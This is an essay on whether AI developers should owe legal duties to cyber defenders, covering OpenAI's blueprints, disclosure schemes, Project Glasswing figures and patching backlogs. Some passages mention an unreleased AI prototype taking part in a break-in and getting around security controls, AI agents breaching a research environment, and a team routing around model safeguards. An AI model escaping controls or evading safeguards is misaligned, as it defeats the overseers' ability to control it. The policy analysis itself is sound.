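A voluntary programme can also end while defenders still need it. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships for people who protect essential services. The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence* gives the period as six months. If that runs from the announcement on 3 September, the support ends in early March 2027, the year in which the NCSC's Peter Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra. OpenAI may well renew the support, but a water utility cannot rely on that when deciding whether to hire an engineer.

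Defenders can also lack help when an emergency begins. While Hugging Face was investigating the July intrusion, the safeguards on frontier models blocked its team's requests for help analysing the attack. According to the Manhattan Institute, the team completed its work using an open-weight model from China, GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face could host itself. No developer had broken a promise, and safeguards that block discussion of attack code are often working as intended. Still, a legal duty to keep an emergency channel open for verified victims would address this gap and cost far less than a general duty to fund defence.

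### What OpenAI wants made law

On 21 October 2026 OpenAI published *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a blueprint for governments subtitled "Empowering cyber defenders". It matters here because a developer is asking for binding rules in a document about outside defenders.

The central demand is that governments should require frontier developers, services that host models, organisations that offer AI products, and users to "secure the systems they control". The same sentence also lists helping to modernise cyber defences and strengthening public institutions. These are more likely tasks for governments, since it would make little sense to require ordinary users to strengthen public institutions. On that reading, the requirement covers only each group's own systems. For the wider work, OpenAI wants labs and governments to "catalyze investment", and it names underfunded maintenance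 among the problems to solve.

Including users has the odd result that a hospital using an AI service would have a legal duty to secure its own systems, while the help it needs to do so could remain voluntary.

OpenAI's earlier proposals divide the work in much the same way. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published in June, argues that the world "needs more than voluntary commitments" and lists seven elements for a federal law:

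- evaluation and mitigation of severe risks
- published safety frameworks and reports
- annual independent audits
- reporting of critical safety incidents
- security for model weights, the files that make up a trained model
- protection for whistleblowers
- enforceable penalties, with no blanket exemption from liability

None of these requires a developer to help an outside defender. OpenAI says policymakers should invest in cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure.

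The June list covered incidents involving "deployed models", which could have left out an escape by an unreleased research prototype. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI went further with a September list that included prompt written notice whenever a model gets around security controls, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026).

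Sharing flaws remains voluntary in these proposals. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that in August Brockman asked AI labs, security vendors and maintainers to share validated findings and fixes. In October OpenAI proposed a five-stage process for critical flaws in widely used software, based on its work on PHP, a language that runs many websites. Maintainers would make the final decision about who is told first, and OpenAI asked for comments on how long disclosure windows should be. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes this plan, which people could ignore without penalty.

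OpenAI has a fair reason for its division, since a developer controls its own systems and can answer for them, whereas the safety of a hospital network depends largely on the hospital. Stanciuc remarks that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind, and the division also suits OpenAI. Protecting model weights protects its property, while a duty to fund outsiders would only cost it money.

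Duties to secure a developer's own systems help outsiders indirectly, because attackers could use a stolen model, but they do not fix flaws in the software that a hospital, for example, runs. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay published after the release of Mythos Preview, judges that frontier companies' security can roughly stop criminal groups but not hostile states. It notes that an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing.

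### From early warnings to mandatory reports

The idea that developers should have to warn defenders predates current models. In June 2024, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues proposed an early-warning system modelled on coordinated disclosure in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. Each warning would concern a dangerous ability of an AI model, such as finding and exploiting flaws automatically, rather than a single software flaw.

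Their system has three roles. A finder, usually the developer but sometimes an outside researcher, discovers the capability and reports it to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator checks which reports matter and passes them to defenders, mainly the agencies responsible for the area at risk. The defenders then prepare before the news becomes public. In one scenario, a developer discovers an offensive cyber capability before releasing a model, and the government and AI developers use it to protect critical infrastructure.

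The early scheme proposed by O'Brien and colleagues relied on law mainly to secure warnings. They wanted Congress to appoint the coordinator and strengthen the reporting requirements, alongside voluntary routes for other finders to report. They also recommended that developers prepare response plans and work with defenders to identify useful capabilities, but did not propose making this help compulsory.

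At the time, developers already had to report some information under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, although O'Brien and colleagues thought the arrangement made poor use of it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, showing that a duty based on an executive order can disappear almost as easily as a company's promise. California's SB 53, enacted later that year, put incident reporting into state law. But incident reports generally come after something has gone wrong, while the 2024 proposal was meant to give defenders time beforehand.

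The June 2026 executive order revived part of the idea by creating a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate checking vulnerabilities and distributing patches. The clearinghouse resembles the 2024 coordinator, but developers can choose whether to join the order's scheme for early access to models. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, also supports a clearinghouse run by the executive branch.

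In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Rosen and Joe O'Brien, the first author of the 2024 proposal, welcomed the order and called for "targeted legislation" to follow. O'Brien wanted the government's tests to cover models that a company keeps for internal use, since the most capable ones are often used that way long before release. About six weeks later, Hugging Face announced the break-in, in which an unreleased prototype had taken part. O'Brien's colleague Matthew Mittelsteadt proposed expanding the clearinghouse into an exchange where model and cloud providers would share signs of malicious AI agents and help disrupt those agents.

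Gottheimer's bill would again require the first step, telling the government about a dangerous capability, because the National Security Agency would receive both the model and information about its safety tests. A law built on the 2024 proposal would also have to require someone to pass the warning on, in a form they can use, to the people who run the pumps and the hospital networks.

### Objections to a duty

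Critics can fairly say that a vague duty invites token compliance. A company told to provide "reasonable support" could hand out credits that nobody has time to use. Discussing the executive order, Jam Kraprayoon of IAPS points out that a powerful model does little for a hospital with a small security team unless someone also builds suitable tools and helps install them. According to O'Brien and colleagues, vague reporting duties lead some companies to report everything to avoid liability, which overwhelms the recipients, and others to stay silent for fear that a report will fall outside the law's protection.

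Lawmakers should write a narrower duty, which could specify which findings trigger a report, who must receive it and what evidence it must contain. OpenAI's October plan already suggests criteria for choosing early recipients: their protective role, the time they need to act, and whether they can keep a secret. For funding and access, lawmakers could measure results instead of dollars. The August letter, which OpenAI published, asks security companies to count how many organisations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work. Lawmakers could ask the same of developers, although a developer would reasonably object to being held responsible when a utility never installs a patch.

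Fixed rules also become outdated, as Sean Cairncross warned. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and a confirmed way to exploit it at 9.7 months in 2022 and 10 hours in 2026. A reporting deadline that seemed strict in 2022 could now be useless. Legislators can partly address this by putting the basic duty in a statute and letting an agency revise the deadlines and capability thresholds. OpenAI's June blueprint likewise recommends institutions that can update standards as evidence changes. But this gives officials more discretion, which David Sacks fears, and an agency short of experts may revise its rules no faster than Congress would.

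The remaining worry, which Sacks raised, is that large companies will use the rules against small ones. Exempting small developers would help, but a threshold based on revenue would miss a small company that releases a dangerous open-weight model.

The Manhattan Institute suggests a bargain that might reduce this problem. AI companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. Under the institute's plan, companies that claim this protection would commit to regularly releasing capable open-weight models, after independent risk evaluations, so that smaller firms could build on them. Congress could also require them to support defenders. Small companies could avoid this duty by forgoing the protection, and large companies that accepted it would get something they had asked for in return. But any developer could decline both, so the bargain works only if the protection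 is worth more to the company than the support costs.

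## The case that responsibility lies mainly with others

Supporters of voluntary programmes and supporters of legal duties both look to AI developers for help. A third group thinks this is the wrong place to start, because the models expose problems that other people made. It places the duty to fix those problems on the companies that wrote faulty software, the organisations that run it, or the governments that tolerated both. Few people in this group oppose regulation as such, and several want strict laws for these other parties.

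### Old debts of the software industry

Technical debt is work that a software maker puts off to ship a product sooner, and that someone has to do later. In an article abstract reproduced in Bruce Schneier's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), Melissa Hathaway, who worked on cyber policy for Presidents Bush and Obama, blames decades of this debt on an industry that put rapid deployment ahead of secure design. J. Michael Daniel, another former Obama adviser, told ProPublica, "Our tech debt is coming due." The 90 critical bugs that Mythos found in Microsoft's SharePoint software in April alone were already there.

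Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, wrote in Foreign Affairs that the debt grew because American software makers are rarely liable for security failures and have no enforceable minimum standard to meet, which makes unsafe design "a rational business choice". Former Microsoft employees similarly told ProPublica that the company saw fixing security holes as a cost and new products as a source of profit. Microsoft replied that security is its top priority and that it has invested heavily in staff and AI tools to handle the bugs.

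The usual proposed remedy is liability. Zero Day Clock's *Call to Action* demands that vendors be liable for shipping insecure products. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standard for vulnerability disclosure, wants governments to consider liability for commercial vendors. In *Gold Eagle*, she also proposes that companies selling closed-source software give a percentage of their profits to maintain the open-source libraries they use, since voluntary investment is "clearly not sufficient". She therefore agrees with supporters of legal duties that compulsion is needed, but disagrees about who should pay. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act already imposes duties on product makers. Americans have argued about software liability for decades, according to the Atlantic Council's *Design questions in the software liability debate* (2024).

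The argument is strong when the software's maker is a profitable company. Economists often recommend placing a cost on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, and nobody can repair SharePoint more cheaply than Microsoft, which has the code, the engineers and the revenue. This seems reason enough not to require AI developers to pay for repairs to commercial software. If Anthropic had to pay for Microsoft's patches, Microsoft would have even less reason to write safe code.

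But the same reasoning does not remove the duty to report flaws, since an AI developer that has already found one can pass it on with little effort, however old the code is. Open-source projects are another exception, because the maker may be a volunteer who never earned anything from the software. Liability is also slow to help with existing flaws, because new rules would mostly change what companies write in future, while hospitals run code from years ago, some of it no longer supported by its makers. Unfixed flaws are also still accumulating, and Hathaway lists AI-assisted programming among the rising risks, which gives AI developers some part in adding to them.

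### Operators who cannot patch quickly

Even when a maker writes a good patch, an operator may be unable to install it for months. The RSA Conference describes how a fix reaches critical infrastructure. The maintainers of a software library release the fix, and the vendor whose product contains that library builds a new version and tests it for safety or conformity with technical standards. The operator then waits for a maintenance window, and sometimes for an engineer to visit the site. Most hospitals and utilities cannot shorten this process by rebuilding the product themselves.

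One of the RSA Conference's examples is libIEC61850, a software library used in electrical substations. Fixes for it began to appear publicly on 8 May, but the release containing them and the advisory explaining them came 76 days later. In the meantime, an attacker could have studied the fixes while most operators had no reason to think they mattered. The advisory reports no attacks.

Well-funded organisations struggle too. In November the National Security Agency's internal network went down, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed urgent patching of flaws in PHP that AI had helped to find. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that some systems did not come back up after the patch. The agency, however, referred to scheduled routine maintenance. Risky Bulletin reports that CISA's rules now give federal agencies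 as little as three days to fix the most dangerous flaws. The rules allow longer if an agency takes the system offline, but a hospital can seldom do that.

Micah Steffenson of Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, concludes that responsibility now falls to policymakers and operators, who must ask whether their systems can survive what is coming. Project Glasswing may provide more time, Steffenson writes, but it will not change the underlying problem. Jay Gazlay, a CISA official, said in October that most vulnerabilities "can be safely ignored" and that attackers still get in by familiar methods, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. He recommended stronger identity checks, dividing networks into separate parts and watching what data leaves them. Only operators can take these measures, and they don't need a frontier model to do so.

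The Internet Governance Project, a research group, expects operators to act because they have a financial interest in protecting their own networks. That is convincing for a bank, but a small water utility with the same interest may have nobody to act on it, so someone else has to pay for its protection. Kemba Walden, a former acting National Cyber Director, called in Fortune (2026) for investment in these under-resourced parts of infrastructure.

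Governments are the obvious source of support for defenders, since they already have public duties towards water and health. But in April, Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported that the administration had cut CISA's money and staff and proposed further cuts. In May, a letter from House members, published by the Office of Rep. Latta (2026), asked the National Cyber Director to organise a plan for flaws found by AI and to widen defenders' access to the models. A government's failure to pay does not by itself make OpenAI responsible for paying instead, though it does explain why defenders ask the company for help.

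Slow patching limits how much a developer's help can achieve, so it would be unfair to judge a developer by how many pumps a utility has updated. There is still a case for helping, because an early warning is more useful to an operator that needs three months to install a patch than to one that needs three days. The slower operator can put other protections in place while it waits.

### Other models can find the same flaws

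David Mussington, who led infrastructure security at CISA from 2021 to 2024, argues that controlling one company's model does not control the danger. In HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, he calls a proposal for government vetting before release "the wrong chokepoint".

Mussington divides automated hacking into four tasks: spotting a flaw in a piece of code, scanning a large body of code, building and checking an exploit, and carrying out a complete attack. He argues that open-weight models can already do the first three, or could with little extra work, inside a good harness, which is the software around a model that divides up the job, runs tools and returns the results. His main evidence is AgentFlow, a research project from April 2026. AgentFlow used such a harness to run a mid-range open-weight model on the code of Google's Chrome browser.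 The model found ten zero-days, and Google confirmed all of them. Two were critical flaws that let an attacker escape the browser's protective sandbox.

AgentFlow provides good evidence about finding flaws but much less about complete attacks, where AISI's results with the Astra models showed that the choice of model still mattered a great deal. Developers do lose their exclusive position, but only after some months.

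If Mussington is right, forcing a developer to withhold a model achieves little. He still wants more defenders to have access. He complains that Glasswing "protects the protected" and wants federal agencies to extend it to small water utilities, rural electricity cooperatives and regional hospitals. When other models are available, a duty cannot rest on one company's unique control. The developer could still have a duty to share its model, although that duty becomes less valuable as the alternatives improve.

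### The practitioners' letter of June 2026

Security practitioners made a similar argument when the Commerce Department's directive led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook chief security officer now at the security company Corridor, led an open letter titled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections". According to SC Media, it went to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and appeared at freefable.org. SANS, a security training organisation, counted 76 signatories, all security leaders. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* gives more than 120, including other technology professionals, probably because people kept signing.

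The dispute was about a safeguard that stops Fable from finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic said the government believed users could get around it. The signatories answered that Anthropic had already built robust protections, and that withdrawing the models could be dangerous when Chinese open models were only months behind, Virginia Business reports. They asked the government to lift the controls and commit to an "open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risk. Neither request would oblige Anthropic to give defenders anything.

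There is some tension in this position, because if attackers can do as well with other models, defenders presumably can too, and losing Fable should not hurt them much. A possible explanation from SANS is that sophisticated attackers had already combined several models into capable systems, while many defenders relied on a single supervised model and may be less able to assemble their own. If so, the two sides differ in skill more than in access. Fable 5 was back by 2 July, when Luta Security published a post by Moussouris arguing that the cut-off had inconvenienced Chinese developers without slowing them down. Moussouris still wanted broad access for defenders as fast as possible, and less sensitive safeguards.

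### Selling the remedy

Critics also accuse developers of profiting from a danger they increase. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's NCSC, makes a mild version of the charge in *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security* (2026). He writes that AI companies rush out products that cause significant problems, then stop to write letters asking governments and the security industry to deal with the consequences.

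Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* argues that Anthropic, as a company close to a stock market listing, was never going to hold back its best model indefinitely. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April as too dangerous to release, and soon afterwards sold Fable 5, which Forrester describes as the eventual release of that model with guardrails. Defenders who wanted Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions, needed approval and "a hefty wallet". A developer can thus gain twice from each more capable model, because the model alarms potential customers and is also the product they buy for protection.

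Developers answer that the danger does not depend on them. Crellin reported that the August letter attributed the coming attacks to "models around the world" becoming more capable. OpenAI argues that criminals will use whatever tools exist, so the best way to lower the risk is to equip trusted defenders faster than attackers can adapt. It calls this "controlled acceleration", according to CEPA, a policy think tank. Security Point Break (2026) reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that the same improvements made Mythos Preview better at both fixing and exploiting flaws. If so, no company can sell the defensive ability without the offensive one.

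Martin accepts that many AI leaders are acting in good faith and credits them with releasing the new models carefully. He also finds the evidence of damaging criminal use "incredibly thin" so far. This could mean either that the companies exaggerated the threat or that their caution worked.

A conflict of interest is a reason to check a company's claims, but it can't show that they are false. In this case a Microsoft engineering manager with little reason to flatter Anthropic did check, and told colleagues that the bugs Mythos found were "not profound and exotic, but they're real", according to the recording that ProPublica viewed. The conflict matters more when deciding what form help should take. Credits for a developer's own model may attract future customers, whereas a free report to a maintainer does little to attract them. Anyone worried about the conflict should therefore want someone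 other than the developer to decide what counts as support, which is an argument for a legal duty.

Martin makes the narrower request that the companies propose a realistic framework of legal accountability for what AI agents do in cyberspace. Such a framework would cover the break-in at Hugging Face, but not general support for defenders.

### The danger of a central store

A law that makes developers report flaws has to name a recipient, and if that is a government office, the office will accumulate unfixed flaws. The United States already has a voluntary version in Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse set up under the June executive order. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. When Gold Eagle launched in July, the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House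 launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). By late October the clearinghouse was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases.

Moussouris warns that such a store is "a convenient target", since one theft could spare an attacker a thousand separate break-ins. She also recalls that CISA left keys to its Amazon cloud accounts in a public code repository for six months.

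In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency. Criminals were using one of them within weeks, and North Korea built it into the WannaCry attack, as Bovell recounts. Microsoft had issued a patch two months before WannaCry, but many English hospitals had not installed it and had to cancel appointments.

Keeping reports out of government hands would not stop leaks. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes two leaks in one week of October, neither from a central store. Details of the PHP flaws reached a public forum a day early, and a batch of Linux bugs went to a public mailing list instead of the private one. Spreading reports among many recipients limits how much one theft can expose, but it also gives more people the chance to leak one by mistake.

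The Internet Governance Project objects that federal sharing schemes have also worked badly. Participation in CISA's automated system for exchanging threat data fell by 65% from its 2020 peak, leaving 87 participants outside the federal government in 2024. This low turnout suggests that recipients found the data of little use, but because the scheme was voluntary, it is poor evidence about a compulsory one. The group prefers direct contact between AI companies, software makers and operators, as in Glasswing. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts were also sceptical of Gold Eagle's promises, though they thought it could help organisations decide what to fix first.

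### When a government wants to keep a flaw

A government might also decide to use a reported flaw for its own hacking. The United States has a procedure for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means the competing interests of different agencies. The White House published its charter in November 2017. It works as follows:

1. An agency that learns of a flaw that is new and not publicly known notifies a secretariat at the National Security Agency, and recommends either disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret.
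2. The secretariat informs the other agencies, and any with an interest in the flaw can agree or object.
3. If they cannot settle the matter, a board of officials from intelligence, defence, law enforcement and civilian departments decides, by majority vote if necessary. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.
4. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the software's maker. If it is to keep the flaw, the board reviews the case every year.

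The board considers how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how much damage it could do. It weighs these against the flaw's value for spying, police work or military operations, and against the effects on American companies and foreign partners. The charter states a general preference for disclosure.

The process is only executive policy, so a president can change it, and its deliberations are secret. Agreements with outside suppliers can also keep flaws out of it. In 2016 the FBI did not submit the method it had bought for unlocking an attacker's iPhone, because it had not bought the technical details. The National Security Agency is reportedly using Mythos, according to CEPA, and a board that discusses flaws case by case would struggle if models found thousands of them.

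These dangers are a strong objection to a law that has developers report unpatched flaws only to the government (China already requires software makers to report flaws to the state), but a much weaker objection to a duty to tell the maker. Once the maker knows, officials can no longer keep the flaw from the people who would fix it, although they could still exploit it until operators install the patch. A legislature could have developers send the full details to the maker, but give the government only the product's name and the flaw's severity until a patch is ready. This would reduce the risk of officials exploiting the flaw and make a stolen database less useful.

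## Sharing vulnerability findings: what gets found, reported and fixed

Reporting a flaw improves security only once a patch exists and users have installed it. The benefit of sharing findings, and any further benefit from a legal duty to share them, therefore depends on how many flaws get through each stage from discovery to an installed patch. Anthropic publishes figures for most of these stages, so its Project Glasswing is the best available test of how much voluntary sharing achieves.

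### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Glasswing in April 2026 with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered usage credits and donations. The company promised on its launch page, *Project Glasswing*, to share what it learned "so the whole industry can benefit".

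Partners in the programme use the Mythos Preview model to search their own code, and Anthropic separately scans open-source projects and reports what it finds to their maintainers.

According to Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the project's partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month, and most partners found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single Firefox release, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier release with an older Claude model. These organisations own the code, so they can patch it without persuading anyone else.

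In June, Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they brought in industries that the first group had mostly lacked, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic, which by then regarded finding vulnerabilities as the easy part, also said it would gradually shift its help to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the fixes deployed.

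Anthropic has kept a fair amount of its promise to the wider industry. It published first results within seven weeks, opened a public dashboard of its open-source findings, and offered qualifying customers' security teams the scanning tools that partners had used. From May it also allowed partners to pass their findings to regulators, maintainers and the press, as Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* reports. But this sharing is optional, and the May report does not include the number of the 10,000 flaws that partners had fixed. The public record is much better for Anthropic's own scanning of open-source code.

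### From candidate to patch

One of those open-source findings was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that runs on billions of devices. Mythos Preview found a way to forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, which would let an attacker make a fake bank site look genuine. The maintainers have patched the flaw, but most findings are still unfixed.

A finding starts as a candidate, which is anything a model flags as a flaw. Anthropic then uses one of two routes. On the slower route, one of six outside security firms reproduces the problem, judges its severity and writes a report for the maintainer. On the faster route, Anthropic reports the candidate to the maintainer without this check, sometimes because the maintainer has asked for raw findings. Anthropic (2026) gives the following totals for the year to 2 November.

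| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainer | 3,635 |
| Patched by the maintainer | 629 |
| Patch installed by users | No figure |

Outside firms had reviewed only about one in six candidate vulnerabilities, and roughly 28,000 had been neither reviewed nor directly reported. Anthropic says this human review is the step that limits its pace.

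The firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of them, which leaves about 4,100. Somebody else had already reported some of these, and maintainers were unlikely to fix others because an attacker could hardly reach the code. But Anthropic acknowledges that it and its partners have not reported many confirmed bugs because they lack the capacity. Maintainers may therefore be unaware of real flaws in public software that Anthropic knows about.

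By November, the 5,087 reports had led to 629 patches, or 12%. That share is low partly because many of the reports were recent. On 22 May the dashboard showed 1,596 reports and 97 patches, according to the copy in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), posted to a mailing list on open-source security. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by that date, 967 of the 1,596 reports would have had no known patch more than five months later, and the true number is surely higher. Some of those reports were false alarms or bugs that maintainers decided to leave alone, and Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an advisory. In May, Anthropic expected "many more patches to land soon" as its 90-day disclosure windows ran down, but that has happened only in part.

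Between the two dates, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and maintainers released about three patches a day. The number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

In May Anthropic said serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. The programme was only weeks old, so the average could include only flaws that maintainers had fixed quickly, which may be why it seems inconsistent with this backlog.

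Anthropic cannot say how many users have installed the patches, but other evidence suggests that installation is slow too. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, surveyed organisations for its 2026 assessment and found that 45% of providers that manage IT systems for others took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems (Help Net Security, *EU cyber scores look healthy*, 2026). These delays also leave the providers' customers waiting for fixes.

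Open-source components are harder still, because a company may not know that its software contains them. IBM and Red Hat cite a study of flaws in third-party code in which about half were still unfixed after 358 days. The two companies also modelled a hypothetical flaw in a common Java tool. They estimated that 285,000 business applications might need the fix and that repairing them separately would take 5.7 million hours of engineering (Kumari, 2026, *AI makes finding open source flaws easier*), or 20 hours per application. IBM and Red Hat sell help with this sort of work, so they benefit from a high estimate, but even a quarter of it would be about 1.4 million hours.

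The unpatched flaws will also become easier for attackers to find. ENISA (2026) estimated in the summer that open-weight models might match frontier models within 9 to 12 months, which is slower than AISI's figures suggest. On either estimate, anyone with a good open-weight model could rediscover many of the flaws Anthropic reported in May while some users still lack a patch.

### How far to trust the numbers

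The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidate vulnerabilities they reviewed. Anthropic chose and engaged these firms, so the maintainers' own judgement would be more convincing.

ENISA and CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU's own institutions, used several frontier models, including OpenAI's, to examine 27 software projects, and reported the results in November 2026. Maintainers assessed 88 of the potential issues and confirmed about 84 (95%) as genuine. OpenAI, which gave the agencies access to its models and has an interest in the result, presents this as evidence for combining AI with human expertise.

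That seems a fair reading, but the 95% covers only issues that maintainers assessed, so we can't tell from it how many raw candidates the models produced or how many the reviewers discarded beforehand. It is good evidence that findings from a careful team are nearly always real, but not that a hospital's only IT technician could run the same model on some code and trust the output.

Claude has tended to rate flaws as more severe than software maintainers do. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings about five months into Glasswing in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A maintainer who believed Claude's ratings would treat nearly everything as urgent.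 The outside firms had already corrected some of this overrating in Anthropic's own figures. Of 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical, they and Anthropic confirmed 62% at that level.

Garrity also questions whether so many of the findings are real, because the ledger held more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones (202). Rejecting a report is usually quicker than fixing a flaw, so this comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. The 247 made up about 9% of the ledger's entries, roughly what one would expect if Anthropic's claimed accuracy at the time, 91.4%, were correct. Garrity's criticism of the bookkeeping is stronger. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws when the ledger listed 202, and the ledger's separate lists of public advisories were inconsistent. Irregular updates may explain part of this, since Anthropic had not updated the ledger from May until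 shortly before Garrity looked.

Bruce Schneier, a security writer, was harsher about the May report. In his piece *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he found "something fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without seeing the details. The objection is hard to answer because a responsible finder should not publish the details of unpatched flaws.

In its ledger, Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, a short string computed from the full details that nobody can use to work out those details. When Anthropic later discloses them, anyone can recompute the hash to check that they haven't changed. The hash doesn't show that the finding is real or serious. The ledger's commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records, so they can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared in public.

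### Good reports can overwhelm people too

The main complaint about AI-written bug reports used to be that they were worthless. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data transfer tool included in a vast number of programs and devices. His project stopped paying bounties for bug reports after a flood of worthless AI-written ones, and the flood stopped. Better reports, also written with the help of AI, then began to arrive in greater numbers. The share that were real vulnerabilities rose above its level in 2024, before the flood. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) quotes Stenberg's prediction that "this avalanche is going to make maintainer overload even worse".

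Curl's maintainers stopped accepting security reports during July because they needed a rest, and started again on 3 August, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software*. Even someone who wanted to disclose a serious flaw in curl responsibly had to wait. Some maintainers have also asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they need more time to design patches. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects and has taken part in Glasswing from the start, has responded by enlarging its security team, which a project with only two volunteers can't do.

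The work a finder does before sending a report matters a lot. In November Microsoft and GitHub published the results of a system called Codename MDASH, which had examined six open-source projects and flagged 9,791 potential problems. After removing duplicates, sorting the rest automatically and having specialists check what was left, the companies sent maintainers 99 reports, each with a proposed fix. The security firm Trail of Bits keeps a similar tally for its Patch the Planet initiative, which covers 70 codebases and often supplies fixes with its reports.

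| Programme | Reports to maintainers | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, to 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| Patch the Planet | 2,036 | 466 | 23% |
| Microsoft and GitHub, to 15 November 2026 | 99 | 55 | 56% |

The comparison is rough, so the table cannot prove that proposing a fix explains the difference in results. Microsoft and GitHub worked with six projects, some of them well known, while Anthropic reported to 680. The programmes also started at different times, and Trail of Bits had another 213 fixes waiting for maintainers to accept them. The results do fit what maintainers have been saying, that they lack time to repair flaws more than they lack reports of them.

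Even a small fix can break other programs that depend on the old behaviour or introduce a new flaw, so a maintainer has to understand the change before accepting it. Somebody who doesn't know the code can generate a patch in minutes, but an experienced maintainer may need much longer to check it.

Companies that repair their own software avoid most of these problems. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its scanning product, Claude Security, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from all of Anthropic's reports by November. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to businesses fixing their own code.

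### Deadlines, and what happens to a secret

A finder who reports a flaw privately has to decide how long to keep it secret. If they publish it too soon, attackers learn of the flaw before a patch exists, but if they never publish it, a careless vendor can ignore the report for years.

Anthropic follows the software industry's usual compromise and publishes a flaw 90 days after discovery or around 45 days after a patch becomes available, whichever comes first, so that users have time to update. Outside firms had checked only a little over a third of the reports it had sent by November. The rest went straight to maintainers, and Anthropic warns that these may include false positives.

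Google's rules come from Project Zero, its team of vulnerability researchers. The team also gives makers 90 days to patch a flaw. If they patch it in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing technical details. The deadline is seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. In July 2025 Google began a trial in which it announces, about a week after reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires, but withholds the technical details. The trial includes Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding bugs. The announcements are meant to warn companies further down the supply chain that a patch is coming, though attackers also learn where to look.

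OpenAI, by contrast, deliberately set no default deadline in its June 2025 disclosure policy, because it expects AI to find more complex bugs that take longer to fix well. The policy does commit the company to validating its findings and reporting them privately. Having no deadline is easier on maintainers, but it also removes the pressure that makes a slow commercial vendor act. In October 2026, OpenAI was still inviting comments on how long the disclosure window should be.

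All three policies depend on nobody else finding the flaw during the wait, an assumption that is getting weaker. Garrity found 18 cases in which maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic told them about it. In each case, someone else who wanted the flaw fixed had presumably found it first.

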